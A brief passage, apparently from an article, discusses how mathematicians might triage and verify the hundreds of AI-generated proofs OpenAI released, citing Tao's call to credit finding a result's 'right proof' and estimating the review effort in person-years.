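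In a 2026 lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao called for mathematicians to give more credit for this sort of digestion and less for being first. He especially values the stage at which a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". OpenAI alone released hundreds of solutions in October. If 300 of them each needed four experts for a month, the work would take 100 person-years, so mathematicians will have to choose among them. A proof that settles only one question can wait longer than one whose method would settle others, but somebody usually has to read much of a proof to tell which kind it is.
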